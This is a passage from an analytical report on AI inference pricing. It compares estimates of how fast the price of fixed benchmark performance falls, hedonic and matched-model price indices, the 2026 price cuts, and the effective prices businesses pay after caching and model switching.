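S is the standard deviation of the true trends within the class. In the example above, all the technologies had the same true trend, so S and w are zero and the measured trend gets no weight. If S were 0.10, the measured trend would have a weight of 47 per cent with two years of data and 90 per cent with twenty. The weights assume that trends within the class follow a normal distribution. The trends of the 66 technologies on Farmer and Lafond's list do not, because a handful of the technologies improved far faster than the rest. For a technology that might be one of these, the class average has to come from hardware as well as from the whole list.

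## Measuring the price of a fixed level of AI performance

The fixed-performance price is the lowest price of reaching a set benchmark score. In the broadest estimates, it has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 per year, though estimates from single benchmarks range from 1.7 to 900. After three years, work that cost $10 would cost 8 cents if the price fell by a factor of 5 per year, and about half a cent if it fell by a factor of 13.

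### The threshold method

The basic method has three steps.

1. Choose a benchmark and a score on it, often the score of a well-known model.
2. Find the cheapest model on the market that reaches the score at each date. A new model enters the series only if it is cheaper than every earlier one that qualified.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of these prices over time. Its slope is the log rate.

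The research institute Epoch AI applied this method to GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 33 per cent on it in March 2023. The table shows each cheaper model that did at least as well.

| Date | Cheapest qualifying model | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
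| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| 10 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| 13 December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The fitted line gives a log rate of about −3.7 per year, which means the price fell by a factor of about 40 each year. Farmer and Lafond's estimator, which uses only the first and last prices, would give a factor of about 27. The estimates differ because the price fell in steps, dropping from $15 to 13 cents in eleven weeks in early 2024 and then hardly moving for seven months.

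A score of 33 per cent is also low. Each GPQA question has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25 per cent on average. The 40-fold figure describes the price of doing slightly better than chance on a hard test, a level of performance few buyers want.

### Estimates from 2024 and early 2025

*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave an early estimate of how fast the price of a fixed level of performance falls. It measured performance by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. In November 2021, GPT-3 was the only publicly available model that could score 42 per cent, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a small model from Meta's Llama family could match that score for 6 cents per million tokens, so the price had fallen a thousandfold, or tenfold per year. For a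 score of 83 per cent, which GPT-4 was the first to reach, the price fell 62-fold in about 20 months, or roughly 12-fold per year.

Appenzeller considered only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so may have missed cheaper ones, and called the method "far from perfect". Later studies with much better data have nevertheless produced central estimates both above and below 10.

In March 2025, Epoch AI published results for six benchmarks in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025). The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines all occurred in the most recent year and might not persist.

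The upper figure, a 900-fold fall per year, is for matching GPT-4o's score of 53 per cent on GPQA Diamond, and it is based on only four models over seven months. The price fell about 63-fold in that time, from $7.50 to 12 cents, and the 900 comes from extrapolating that pace to a full year. If the last model, Microsoft's Phi 4, had come out a few months later, a line through the other three would have given a fall of about 30-fold per year. The lower figure, 9-fold per year, is for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU, and it is more reliable because it is based on six models over 19 months.

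### Counting the tokens each answer takes

These early estimates used prices per token, which don't account for how many tokens a model uses for each answer. The cost of running the whole benchmark is a better measure.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, which first appeared in November 2025, calculated that cost. They multiplied the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark by the lowest token prices on offer, which they took from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. Instead of choosing one threshold, they fitted a regression to models with many different scores:

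ln(cost of running the benchmark) = β0 + β1·ln(Y/(1−Y)) + β2·t

Y is the model's score as a fraction, t is time in years, and β2 is the log rate at a constant score. The term ln(Y/(1−Y)) stretches the scale near the top and bottom, so a rise from 90 to 95 per cent counts as a larger gain than a rise from 50 to 55. The main results include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

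| Benchmark | Data points | Times cheaper per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 53 | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 42 | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 13 | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise these results as a price fall of 5 to 10 times per year. A factor below 1 would mean a price rise, so the software data are consistent with no fall. This makes it harder to forecast the cost of coding work, one of the main commercial uses of AI.

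Prices fell more slowly when the regression included models that an earlier model had beaten, by a factor of 3.8 per year for GPQA Diamond, 7.0 for AIME and 1.6 for SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the makers of those models were aiming for something else, such as speed. A buyer who needs a fast answer or a particular skill may therefore save less than the main results imply.

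They give three reasons why their estimates are lower than Epoch AI's. They counted tokens, their data started later and so missed the earliest price falls, and they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Counting tokens probably explains little of the gap with the 2025 estimates. In a passage quoted on the blog Simian Words, Epoch AI reported that the cost of running its tests had fallen about as fast as the price per token. The largest difference was between falls of 200 and 400 times per year, or log rates of −5.3 and −6.0. Token counts matter more in later data, which contain many more reasoning models. The highest 2025 figures came from short data series, which seem a more likely cause of the gap.

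Gundlach and colleagues also left out price increases that occurred when cheap providers stopped hosting an old model. That makes sense for measuring technical progress, but a company that had built its product around the old model would have had to pay the higher price or switch models.

### The plunging price of thought

*The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, September 2026), the most recent large estimate, measures the cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. It uses the cost per question, which accounts for the number of tokens a model uses. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by an average of 47 per cent a quarter, or a factor of about 13 a year.

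*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary for Epoch AI's newsletter, gives separate rates of price decline by subject and by how long ago a model first reached a given score.

| | Fall per quarter | Times cheaper per year | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13 | 92% |
| Games | 39 to 43% | 7 to 10 | 86 to 90% |
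| Mathematics | 50 to 52% | 16 to 19 | 94 to 95% |
| When a model first reaches a score | 66% | 75 | 99% |
| Two years later | 32% | 4.7 | 79% |

Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell faster for mathematics than for science. Their confidence interval for AIME contains the overall figure of 13, while their interval for GPQA Diamond ends just below 13. The two studies do not really conflict, since they cover different years and mostly different benchmarks.

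The best-known example from the report concerns a score of 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series reached it for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold fall by Roodman and Bye's calculation. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, uses this example to illustrate the average fall of 13-fold per year, but at that rate the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months. It actually fell more than 80-fold per year, close to the rate that Roodman and Bye give for a newly reached score.

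Progress has also been uneven. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A forecaster using that benchmark in the spring would have seen a plateau. McNerney and colleagues' model of a product with one bottleneck component produces the same pattern.

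### Why the fall slows as a score gets older

The price falls 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter after two years. Roodman and Bye describe the later fall as half as fast, which is true of these percentages. The log rates are −1.08 and −0.39 a quarter, so by that measure the later fall is a little over a third as fast.

Their possible explanation is that a company can charge extra while it has the only model that reaches a given score, and then competitors and better technology bring the price down. This resembles the Boston Consulting Group's "shake-up". If this is right, part of the early fall in price comes from a shrinking profit margin and cannot continue for long.

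Gundlach and colleagues found something similar when they sorted models by score. The cost of achieving the highest GPQA Diamond scores fell by a factor of 31 per year, while the cost of achieving the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7. They suggest that different technical or economic forces may affect more capable models. One example is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

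These may be the same effect. In 2024 and 2025, models had only recently reached the high scores, but they had reached the low scores years earlier. To separate the effects of difficulty and age, a researcher has to follow the same score over time. Emberson and Roodman did this and found that the price of reaching a given score tends to fall more slowly as time passes, even though the score is no easier to reach than before. This suggests that age explains at least part of the difference.

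The age of the required performance therefore matters at least as much to a forecaster as the choice between price falls of 5 and 13 times per year. Suppose a company spends $1,000 a month on a task and always switches to the cheapest model that can do it. If a model first managed the task two years ago, the monthly bill a year from now would be about $213 with prices falling 4.7 times per year. It would be $77 at the overall average rate and $13 at the rate for a newly reached score. Even $213 may be too low, because the fall could slow further in the third year.

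The average depends on the mix of old and new scores in the data. A study with more newly reached scores would find a faster fall in price even if the market had not changed.

### AI and earlier technologies

Roodman and Bye say that AI has been getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity. These multiples are easy to misread as ratios between the factors by which prices fall each year. AI's yearly factor is 13, so on that reading the factor for batteries would be 13/18, or 0.72, and their price would have risen by more than a third every year.

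The multiples make sense as ratios of log rates. AI's log rate is −ln(13), or −2.56, and an eighteenth of that is −0.14. TechSpot reports that batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024, and dividing ln(100) by 33 years also gives a rate of decline of 0.14. For computing, a sixth of AI's log rate, continued from 1940 to 2001, implies that it became about 200 billion times cheaper, and TechSpot mentions hundreds of billions.

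The table converts all four multiples to annual falls, using the periods that Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives for each technology.

| Technology | Period | AI's log rate as a multiple | Log rate | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, fixed performance | 2021–2026 | 1 | −2.56 | 92% |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2022 | 4 | −0.64 | 47% |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 6 | −0.43 | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 18 | −0.14 | 13% |
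| Electricity | 1892–1973 | 54 | −0.05 | 5% |

The multiples depend on the period each series covers. Farmer and Lafond's log rate of −0.84 for DNA sequencing would make AI three times faster, not four. The electricity record stops in 1973, near the start of the long rise in the cost of American coal power, so more recent data would probably make AI's lead larger. The AI series has detailed data only from 2023. For the two years before that, Roodman and Bye rely on what they call coarser evidence.

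More seriously, the comparison sets five years of AI prices against the full records of other technologies, including their slow decades. It would be fairer to use the fastest five years in each record. AI would probably still come first. Its price falls 13-fold per year, or 12.8 log units in five years. Batteries fell by only 4.6 log units in 33 years. DNA sequencing fell by about 13.5 in 21 years, and nearly all of that decline would have had to happen within five years to match AI. Computing fell by 26 in 61 years, so it would have needed about half of its decline within five years.

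We can therefore be fairly confident that AI prices have fallen the fastest, but we can infer little from this about the next ten years. The other technologies' rates of decline are averages over decades, and AI doesn't yet have decades of price data.

### Buyers who cannot use the cheapest model

The threshold method assumes that a buyer switches as soon as a cheaper model reaches the score. TechSpot points out that the report does not measure the average price of every AI product or task. The lowest price in a market can also fall just because there are more sellers. Suppose each new model's price is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $10. The cheapest of four models then costs $2 on average, and the cheapest of 19 costs 50 cents, which is a fall of three quarters without any technical progress.

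Buyers who can switch suppliers do save this money, so the fixed-performance price should reflect those savings. But this means the price doesn't measure technology alone, and its trend may not apply to buyers who are tied to one supplier.

The cheapest model need not come from a leading company either, so the overall trend can't show whose prices are falling. Tabarrok argues that falling prices make open models, which anyone can download and run, less of a threat to frontier companies, because frontier models are becoming cheaper at any given level of performance. GPT-5.6 Luna is an example. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared models on GPQA Diamond in November 2025, open models dominated the cheap and mid-priced options, and closed models led mainly at the highest scores.

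### Leaked questions and small models

Benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data (contamination), and a developer can train a model to do well on a particular test. Appenzeller acknowledged both problems for MMLU. Contamination exaggerates the fall in price if it raises the scores of newer, cheaper models more than those of older ones, which is plausible because the questions have had longer to spread. It would not affect the trend if it raised all scores equally.

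Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tested how much benchmark contamination could affect a quality-adjusted price index. Excluding the benchmarks flagged for contamination left the ranking of models almost identical, with a correlation of 0.998, but changed the index by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a total decline of 0.73 a year. The index was more sensitive than the ranking because it depends on how much better one model is than another, not only on which is better. A stable ranking therefore does not show that a price index is reliable, although developers sometimes cite one to defend benchmarks that contain suspect questions.

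Zhu's index is a different measure, so the 0.49 correction can't simply be applied to Emberson and Roodman's log rate of −2.56. If it could, and it made the fall slower, the rate would be −2.07, which means prices would fall by a factor of about 8 per year instead of 13.

Small models pose a related problem even when no questions have leaked. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* says that the fast price falls might partly be an artefact of benchmarks, because distilled models do disproportionately well on them but seem more brittle on other work. The same article suggests that below some number of parameters, a model may be too small to have strong general abilities as an agent, however its developer distils it. Short price histories cannot reveal such a floor, if it exists. Even with these caveats, Epoch AI considers a fall of 5 to 10 times per year very fast.

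### Choosing the thresholds and the line

Researchers choose their thresholds after seeing the data. They often use the score of a famous model that was expensive when it came out, so the series starts from a high price. Measuring a trend also requires at least one later model that reaches the same score at a lower price. Scores that stayed expensive can therefore drop out of the results, much as failed products are missing from the Performance Curve Database.

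One remedy is to use every threshold. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* did this for two coding benchmarks, WeirdML and Aider Polyglot. For WeirdML, it tracked the cost of each accuracy level from 5 to 85 per cent, in steps of five points, relative to the cost when a model first reached that level. Halving every two months means becoming 64 times cheaper per year, much faster than Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for software. Measuring every series from the date of first success gives heavy weight to the early period when prices fall fastest.

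That analysis also shows how much the estimated trend depends on the way a researcher fits the line. Ordinary regression treats the scatter as errors in price, inverse regression treats it as errors in the date, and orthogonal regression is a compromise between the two. For Aider Polyglot, the three methods gave the following results from the same data.

| Regression | Halving time, months | Times cheaper per year |
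|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.43 | 31 |
| Orthogonal | 1.41 | about 370 |
| Inverse | 1.03 | about 3,200 |

Ordinary regression suits a forecast of price at a given date, because the date is known and the price is not. It also gives the slowest price fall of the three methods. The methods disagree widely because the points lie far from any single line, so a growth factor is of little use without its regression method and confidence interval.

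### Prices below cost

Nils Lehr, an economist commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary, suggested that subsidies may explain part of the fall in prices. Investors have allowed AI companies to make large losses, so the companies may now be charging less than their costs. Lehr expected the curve to be much flatter after correcting for this. Roodman and Bye's article gives only a general caveat that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market and that the figures are reasonably representative but not exact.

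Even a large subsidy would account for little of the fall in prices over three years. If sellers charged 1.5 times their cost in 2023 and charge half their cost now, prices would have fallen three times as far as costs. Prices fell 13-fold per year, or about 2,200-fold over the three years, so costs would have fallen about 730-fold, or 9-fold per year. For costs to have fallen only 5-fold per year, the ratio of price to cost would have had to shrink by a factor of nearly 18.

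Subsidies matter more over short periods and for future bills. If sellers who charge half their costs had to cover them in full, prices would double. Technical progress that cuts prices by a factor of 13 per year would offset that increase in a little over three months. For a task that models have been able to do for two years, where the factor is 4.7 per year, it would take more than five months.

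## Measuring list prices and what buyers pay

The 13-fold yearly fall in the price of a fixed benchmark score applies to buyers who switch to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears. Most broader measures show slower falls. Economists want to measure price changes across the whole market, including models that were never the cheapest of their kind, while a finance director wants to know what companies paid per token after discounts. Even estimates based on list prices alone range from a fall of 7 per cent a year to nearly 60 per cent for 2025 and early 2026, depending on how the researcher adjusts for quality.

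### Matched-model and hedonic indices

A matched-model index compares each product's price with the price of the same product a month earlier. This works for ammonia, which doesn't change, but works badly for AI because companies usually release a new model instead of improving an existing one and cutting its price.

Anthropic's Opus 4, for example, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. The Decoder reported that its successor, Opus 4.5, was priced at $5 and $25. The next four Opus models, up to Opus 5, kept that price, as Anthropic confirmed for Opus 4.8. If Opus 4 stayed at its old price, a matched-model index of the series would show no change, even though buyers could get a better model for a third of the price and then several further improved models at that same lower price.

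A hedonic index uses regression to estimate what would have happened to prices if quality had stayed the same. Zhu built one from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, mostly taken from archived web pages, and 4,605 benchmark scores. No benchmark covers every model, so the first step was to combine the scores into a single capability scale:

ln(s/(1−s)) = a·(q − d) + noise

Here s is a model's score as a fraction, q is the model's capability, d is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The second step was to regress the price p on capability:

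ln p = constant + b·q + δ(t) + noise

The month effect δ(t) is the part of the log price that capability does not explain, so its monthly change is the price change at constant capability. The coefficient b is the premium that sellers charge for a better model. Zhu re-estimated b in overlapping 13-month windows because the premium shrank over time.

From January 2025 to July 2026, prices fell by 7 per cent a year on the matched-model measure (a log rate of −0.07) and by 40 per cent a year on the hedonic measure (−0.51, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.89 to −0.11). The difference is entirely due to better models. The average list price rose by 0.07 log units a year, but the average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months, which was worth −0.58 a year at the prevailing premium for capability. In the typical window, one standard deviation of capability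 raised the price by about 75 per cent, so a new model one standard deviation better than an old one at the same price counts as a price cut of 43 per cent.

By coincidence, the matched-model rate is close to −0.06, the median for Farmer and Lafond's 66 technologies, and the hedonic rate is close to the −0.48 for their hardware group. A forecaster using the same price lists could therefore conclude that AI prices behave like those of an industrial chemical or like those of computer memory, depending on which rate they chose.

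Zhu notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models without hedonic adjustment for software in the consumer price index. Earlier research found that the official price index for microprocessors understated the price decline once manufacturers stopped cutting the prices of chips already on sale.

### A fall in steps, then none

February and September 2025 account for half of the total decline in Zhu's hedonic index. The index fell about 21 per cent in September, and Zhu attributes 43 per cent of that decline to OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano and 21 per cent to GPT-5 mini. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had the largest effect in February. Models already on sale hardly contributed in either month.

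The whole decline also took place in 2025. The index fell by 0.81 log units between January and December, then rose by 0.05 between December and July 2026, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28. Someone who had only the 2025 data would have extrapolated a fall of 59 per cent a year. Moving the start of the series from January to February 2025 changes the overall rate from −0.51 to −0.43. Zhu writes that a rate from such a short window "supports no forecast of later ones", and Farmer and Lafond's method requires at least five years of data.

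The series ends in July 2026, just before a wave of price cuts. Zhu also collected prices for August, but from live web pages instead of archived ones, which changed the identifier of almost every listing. Including August would change the rate to −0.73, the headline figure in the first version of the paper. But the 203 models with prices in both months had a median price change of zero, so Zhu concluded that the August movement came from the change of source and left that month out.

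The hedonic index falls more slowly than the fixed-performance price partly because it covers the whole range of models, not just the cheapest at each level. But the lowest prices Zhu tracked also fell much more slowly than Emberson and Roodman's log rate of −2.56. Among models more capable than the median model of January 2025, the lowest price per token changed at a log rate of −0.46. Above the 75th percentile, the log rate was −0.84.

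The remaining gap probably has several causes. Emberson and Roodman use data from 2023 onward and measure the cost per question using the cheapest combination of model and reasoning effort. They also include many scores that models had only just reached, and prices fall fastest for those scores. By contrast, half of the models on sale in January 2025 had already passed Zhu's lower threshold.

### Sensitivity to suspect benchmarks

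Zhu's capability scale depends on ten benchmarks with enough scores from both older and newer models to connect the two generations. Nine had enough data to test whether equally capable models from different years scored differently, and on six of those they did. Contamination would produce this result, but so could other differences between generations of models.

Removing the six benchmarks left the ranking of models almost unchanged but slowed the fall in the index. Zhu tried three ways of treating uncertainty in each model's capability, and the size of the effect differed among them.

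| Treatment of uncertainty in capability | Log rate, all ten benchmarks | Log rate without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Draw random values around each estimate | −0.51 (−0.89 to −0.11) | −0.34 (−0.79 to +0.17) |
| Move imprecise estimates towards the average | −0.75 (−1.07 to −0.43) | −0.35 (−0.71 to +0.001) |
| Treat each estimate as exact | −0.89 (−1.19 to −0.59) | −0.38 (−0.72 to −0.04) |

Before seeing the results, Zhu decided to use random draws. The draws don't take prices into account, which weakens the measured link between price and capability and makes the price decline look slower. Treating the estimates as exact would ignore their uncertainty, and Zhu does not know which method is right.

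The rate can change while the ranking stays the same because the premium for capability changes. When the estimates are treated as exact, a model one standard deviation better than another cost 2.7 times as much on the full scale, but 1.6 times as much without the six benchmarks. The models on sale improved by about the same number of standard deviations in both calculations, but each standard deviation added less to the price in the second.

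Across the six combinations, the annual fall ranges from 29 to 59 per cent. After three years, a $10 price would be $3.61 at the slowest rate and 69 cents at the fastest, before allowing for the statistical intervals. Despite this range, matched-model indices understate the fall, since even the slowest hedonic rate is nearly five times the matched-model rate.

The index also gives every listing equal weight, regardless of how many people use it. Zhu could check the effect of this for only 56 models, using 2025 data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many companies' models. The log rate for these models was −1.94 with equal weights and −3.07 with weights based on tokens used. Weighting by usage might therefore make the main index fall faster too, but 56 models on one marketplace are too few to estimate how much faster.

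Zhu could not establish whether the quality-adjusted price per completed task rose or fell. Three versions of the index gave annual log changes of +0.79, +0.31 and −0.48, all with intervals that include zero. The main weakness is the token counts, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured only once, in the summer of 2026. Zhu had to apply them to all earlier months, so the series can't be used to tell whether a model's token use changed over time. Nor can it be used to test Emberson and Roodman's result, because it covers only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest cost at some level in their data. Zhu has withdrawn a per-task finding reported in the first version of the paper.

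### The OECD index and the price-tier study

The OECD built a quality-adjusted price index from the characteristics, prices and providers of AI models. According to Zhu, the index fell by about 80 per cent between March 2023 and January 2025. That is an annual log rate of −0.88, or a fall of 58 per cent a year, which is at the fast end of Zhu's range. This supports Zhu's range loosely at best, because the OECD index ends in the month Zhu's begins, covers more types of AI than text and code, and weights them by an assumed pattern of demand.

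*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) divides models into tiers by price and fits an exponential decline to each tier, using 62 prices from 2020 to 2026.

| Tier, by input price per million tokens | Time for the price to halve | Annual fall | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy, below $0.50 | 1.10 years | 47% | 19% |
| Mid, $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 36% | 31% |
| Flagship, above $5 | 3.59 years | 18% | 3% |

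The fits are poor, particularly for flagships, but the tier definitions are a more basic problem. A flagship whose price falls from $6 to $4 leaves its tier, so the tier's average can never drop below $5, however cheap good models become. Du also does not seem to apply the bands strictly, since the fitted curve for the mid tier starts at about $61 and the example for that tier begins with GPT-4 at $30. It is therefore hard to interpret the halving times as showing how fast the price of either a given product or a given quality falls.

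Du's other estimates show how much the definition matters. Du estimates that the cost of equivalent quality fell 99.3 per cent between early 2023 and late 2025. This is about a sixfold fall each year over eleven quarters, which is close to the lower estimates of the fall in the fixed-performance price and far faster than the fall in any of the tiers.

### The price cuts of summer and autumn 2026

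The flat period in Zhu's index ended with a price war. On 30 July, OpenAI announced in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) that it was cutting prices by 80 per cent for Luna, its smallest current model, and by 20 per cent for the mid-priced Terra. The price of the larger Sol did not change that day. Nolan's *What AI slowdown?* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other on 22 September. The table combines OpenAI's figures with prices Willison collected in *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and later posts.

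| When | Model | Old price, input / output | New price, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna, replacing GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5, replacing Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 |
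| Autumn | Claude Haiku 5.5, replacing Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2, replacing Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 |

Only the July cuts applied to models already on sale, so a matched-model index would exclude the rest of the table, including the 90 per cent cut for Haiku. The 80 per cent cut for Luna would lower an unweighted index of 295 listings, the number in Zhu's index in July, by only about half a per cent.

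Comparing only the cheapest list prices would also be misleading. GPT-5 nano cost $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens in August 2025, and GPT-6 Luna cost more a year later. But Willison calls the older model far weaker, and a hedonic index is meant to measure such improvements in what buyers get at similar prices.

Some of the most important pricing decisions in 2026 left current prices unchanged. Anthropic had planned to raise Sonnet 5's prices from $2 and $10 to $3 and $15 in September, but The Stack reported that Anthropic dropped the increase less than two weeks after OpenAI's July cuts. A customer who had budgeted for the higher prices saved a third, but a chart of Sonnet 5's prices shows no change. Google scheduled the prices of two of its Gemini 4 models to double to $4 and $20 on 1 December.

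Forecasters therefore need to treat temporary offers consistently. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) specifies that "promotional pricing is not a list price". A series based on the launch offer would show Gemini 4's price doubling in December, while one based on the regular price would show no change. Forecasters can use either price, but mixing them in one series will create price changes that no customer experienced.

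It is unclear how much of the price war reflects lower costs. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reports that OpenAI attributed its September prices to better inference and caching. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the corporate spending platform Ramp, put more emphasis on competition.

### Average prices paid

Ramp uses its business customers' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic to calculate the average price they pay per token after any discounts, which it calls the effective price. In September 2026, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put this price at $0.68 per million tokens, down 41 per cent from a peak of $1.15 in March. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the fall had reached 48 per cent by late October.

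A second index, from the data company Silicon Data, weights token prices by volume and includes a wider range of models. Phillips reports that it fell by 54 per cent, from $2.07 in late May to less than $1 in October. Both indices fell, but each fall is measured from a peak, so it looks steeper than a trend over the whole period would. Annualising the falls would exaggerate the difference further.

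The price levels are less reliable than the changes in price. Phillips gives Ramp's peak as $1.22 in late February, not $1.15 in March. A separate Ramp analysis put the April average at $0.72. For that figure to fit either peak, the price would have to have fallen by more than a third within weeks and then stayed almost flat until September. It is more likely that the analyses weighted prices differently. A forecaster should take both prices in any comparison from the same release.

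These averages are all far below the list prices of the leading models. In April, businesses paid about $1.00 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, whose list price was $5 for input and $25 for output. At the three-to-one ratio of input to output tokens that Zhu uses, its average list price would be $10, about ten times what businesses paid.

Caching can account for most of that difference. An AI agent working through a long task sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, and Willison estimates that more than 90 per cent of input tokens in longer agent sessions are cached. The table shows the effect using an invented mix of tokens. It also applies the prices of Opus 5.5, for which Anthropic cut the cached rate by 60 per cent and the other rates by 20 per cent. It leaves out the extra charge for storing text in the cache.

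| Type of token | Share of all tokens | Opus 5, per million | Opus 5.5, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 94% | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| New input | 5% | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| Output | 1% | $25.00 | $20.00 |
| Average paid | | $0.97 | $0.59 |

The average price falls by 39 per cent, nearly twice the headline cut. Anthropic had made a similar change to its top model three weeks earlier. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 kept its base prices of $10 and $50 but lowered the charge for reusing earlier text. Most list-price indices would show no change for Fable, though customers with long sessions paid less.

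Caching can also lower the average price per token when rates stay the same. If a company moves from short questions to long agent sessions, a larger share of its tokens is cached, so its average price per token drops even as its total bill rises. Chris Clark of OpenRouter told Phillips that the growth of agents was contributing to the fall in token prices for this reason. This part of the decline reflects a change in what customers buy, so it is weak evidence that a given piece of work has become cheaper.

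Customers also switched to cheaper models. Ramp found that the share of tokens going to frontier models fell from a peak of 53 per cent in August to 45 per cent in early September, and some companies had made cheaper models the default for their staff. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that between 1 August and early September, OpenAI's effective price fell by 38 per cent to 48 cents, and Anthropic's fell by 22 per cent to 90 cents.

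Switching away from frontier models probably explains only a small part of those falls. Suppose frontier tokens cost $1.00, as Opus 4.6 did in April, and all others cost 62 cents, as the mid-priced Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. If the frontier share then fell from 53 to 45 per cent, the average price would fall by about 4 per cent. If the other tokens cost 7 cents, the price Ramp observed for GPT-5 nano, the average would fall by 13 per cent. Lower rates, more caching and switching within each group would have to account for the rest.

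Analysts disagree about the role of open models. Steve Hou of Silicon Data says a move towards them is one cause of the fall. Ramp estimates that only 6.4 per cent of the businesses that pay for AI on its platform use open models. It bases this on how many pay for services that route requests between models. Both could be right about their own data. Ramp's index covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it drops customers who leave for an open model. Open models can therefore lower that index mainly by forcing the two companies to compete. Silicon Data's index falls directly when customers move to cheaper open models.

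### Choosing a series

A company that must keep using one specific model, perhaps because a regulator approved that version, needs the model's price history and the terms of its own contract. A matched-model index is useful here because it measures how often sellers change the prices of existing products. Given the 7 per cent annual fall in Zhu's data, such a company should probably expect only small price cuts unless it can switch models.

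To measure how much more AI people are using, an economist needs a hedonic index, reported with the range across methods. If spending on AI doubled in a year, the quantity bought would have risen 2.1-fold using Zhu's matched-model rate and 3.3-fold using the hedonic rate. Using the two ends of the hedonic range, the increase would be 2.8-fold or 4.9-fold.

Investors need to know both the average price paid and the volume sold. Ramp reported in October that its customers' spending had stayed flat for two months while their token use kept growing. When spending is flat, a 20 per cent fall in the average price means that customers used 25 per cent more tokens and sellers earned no extra revenue. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, adds that chip rental prices rose over the same year, so revenue per token was falling while one of the main costs was rising.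 A fall in the average price has the same effect on revenue whether it comes from price cuts, caching or switching to cheaper models. Forecasters need to know the cause, however, because switching can lower the average only until customers use few expensive models.

A company budgeting for its own use should start with its own invoices, split into cached input, new input and output for each model. It can check whether it is overpaying by comparing what it pays with Ramp's average. That average is a poor guide to how much the company will save from the next price cut, because the saving depends on its token mix. When Opus 5.5 replaced Opus 5, a company with the token mix in the table above saved 39 per cent, while one that used no caching saved 20 per cent.

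## The rising cost of using the newest models on harder tasks

A cut in the price per token saves a company money only if its work takes about as many tokens as before. Newer models often use far more tokens on harder work, so the cost of a task can rise while list prices fall. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, but the cost of running the best available model on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year.

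### Tokens, attempts and successes

The cost of a task is the product of two numbers:

cost per task = price per token × tokens per task

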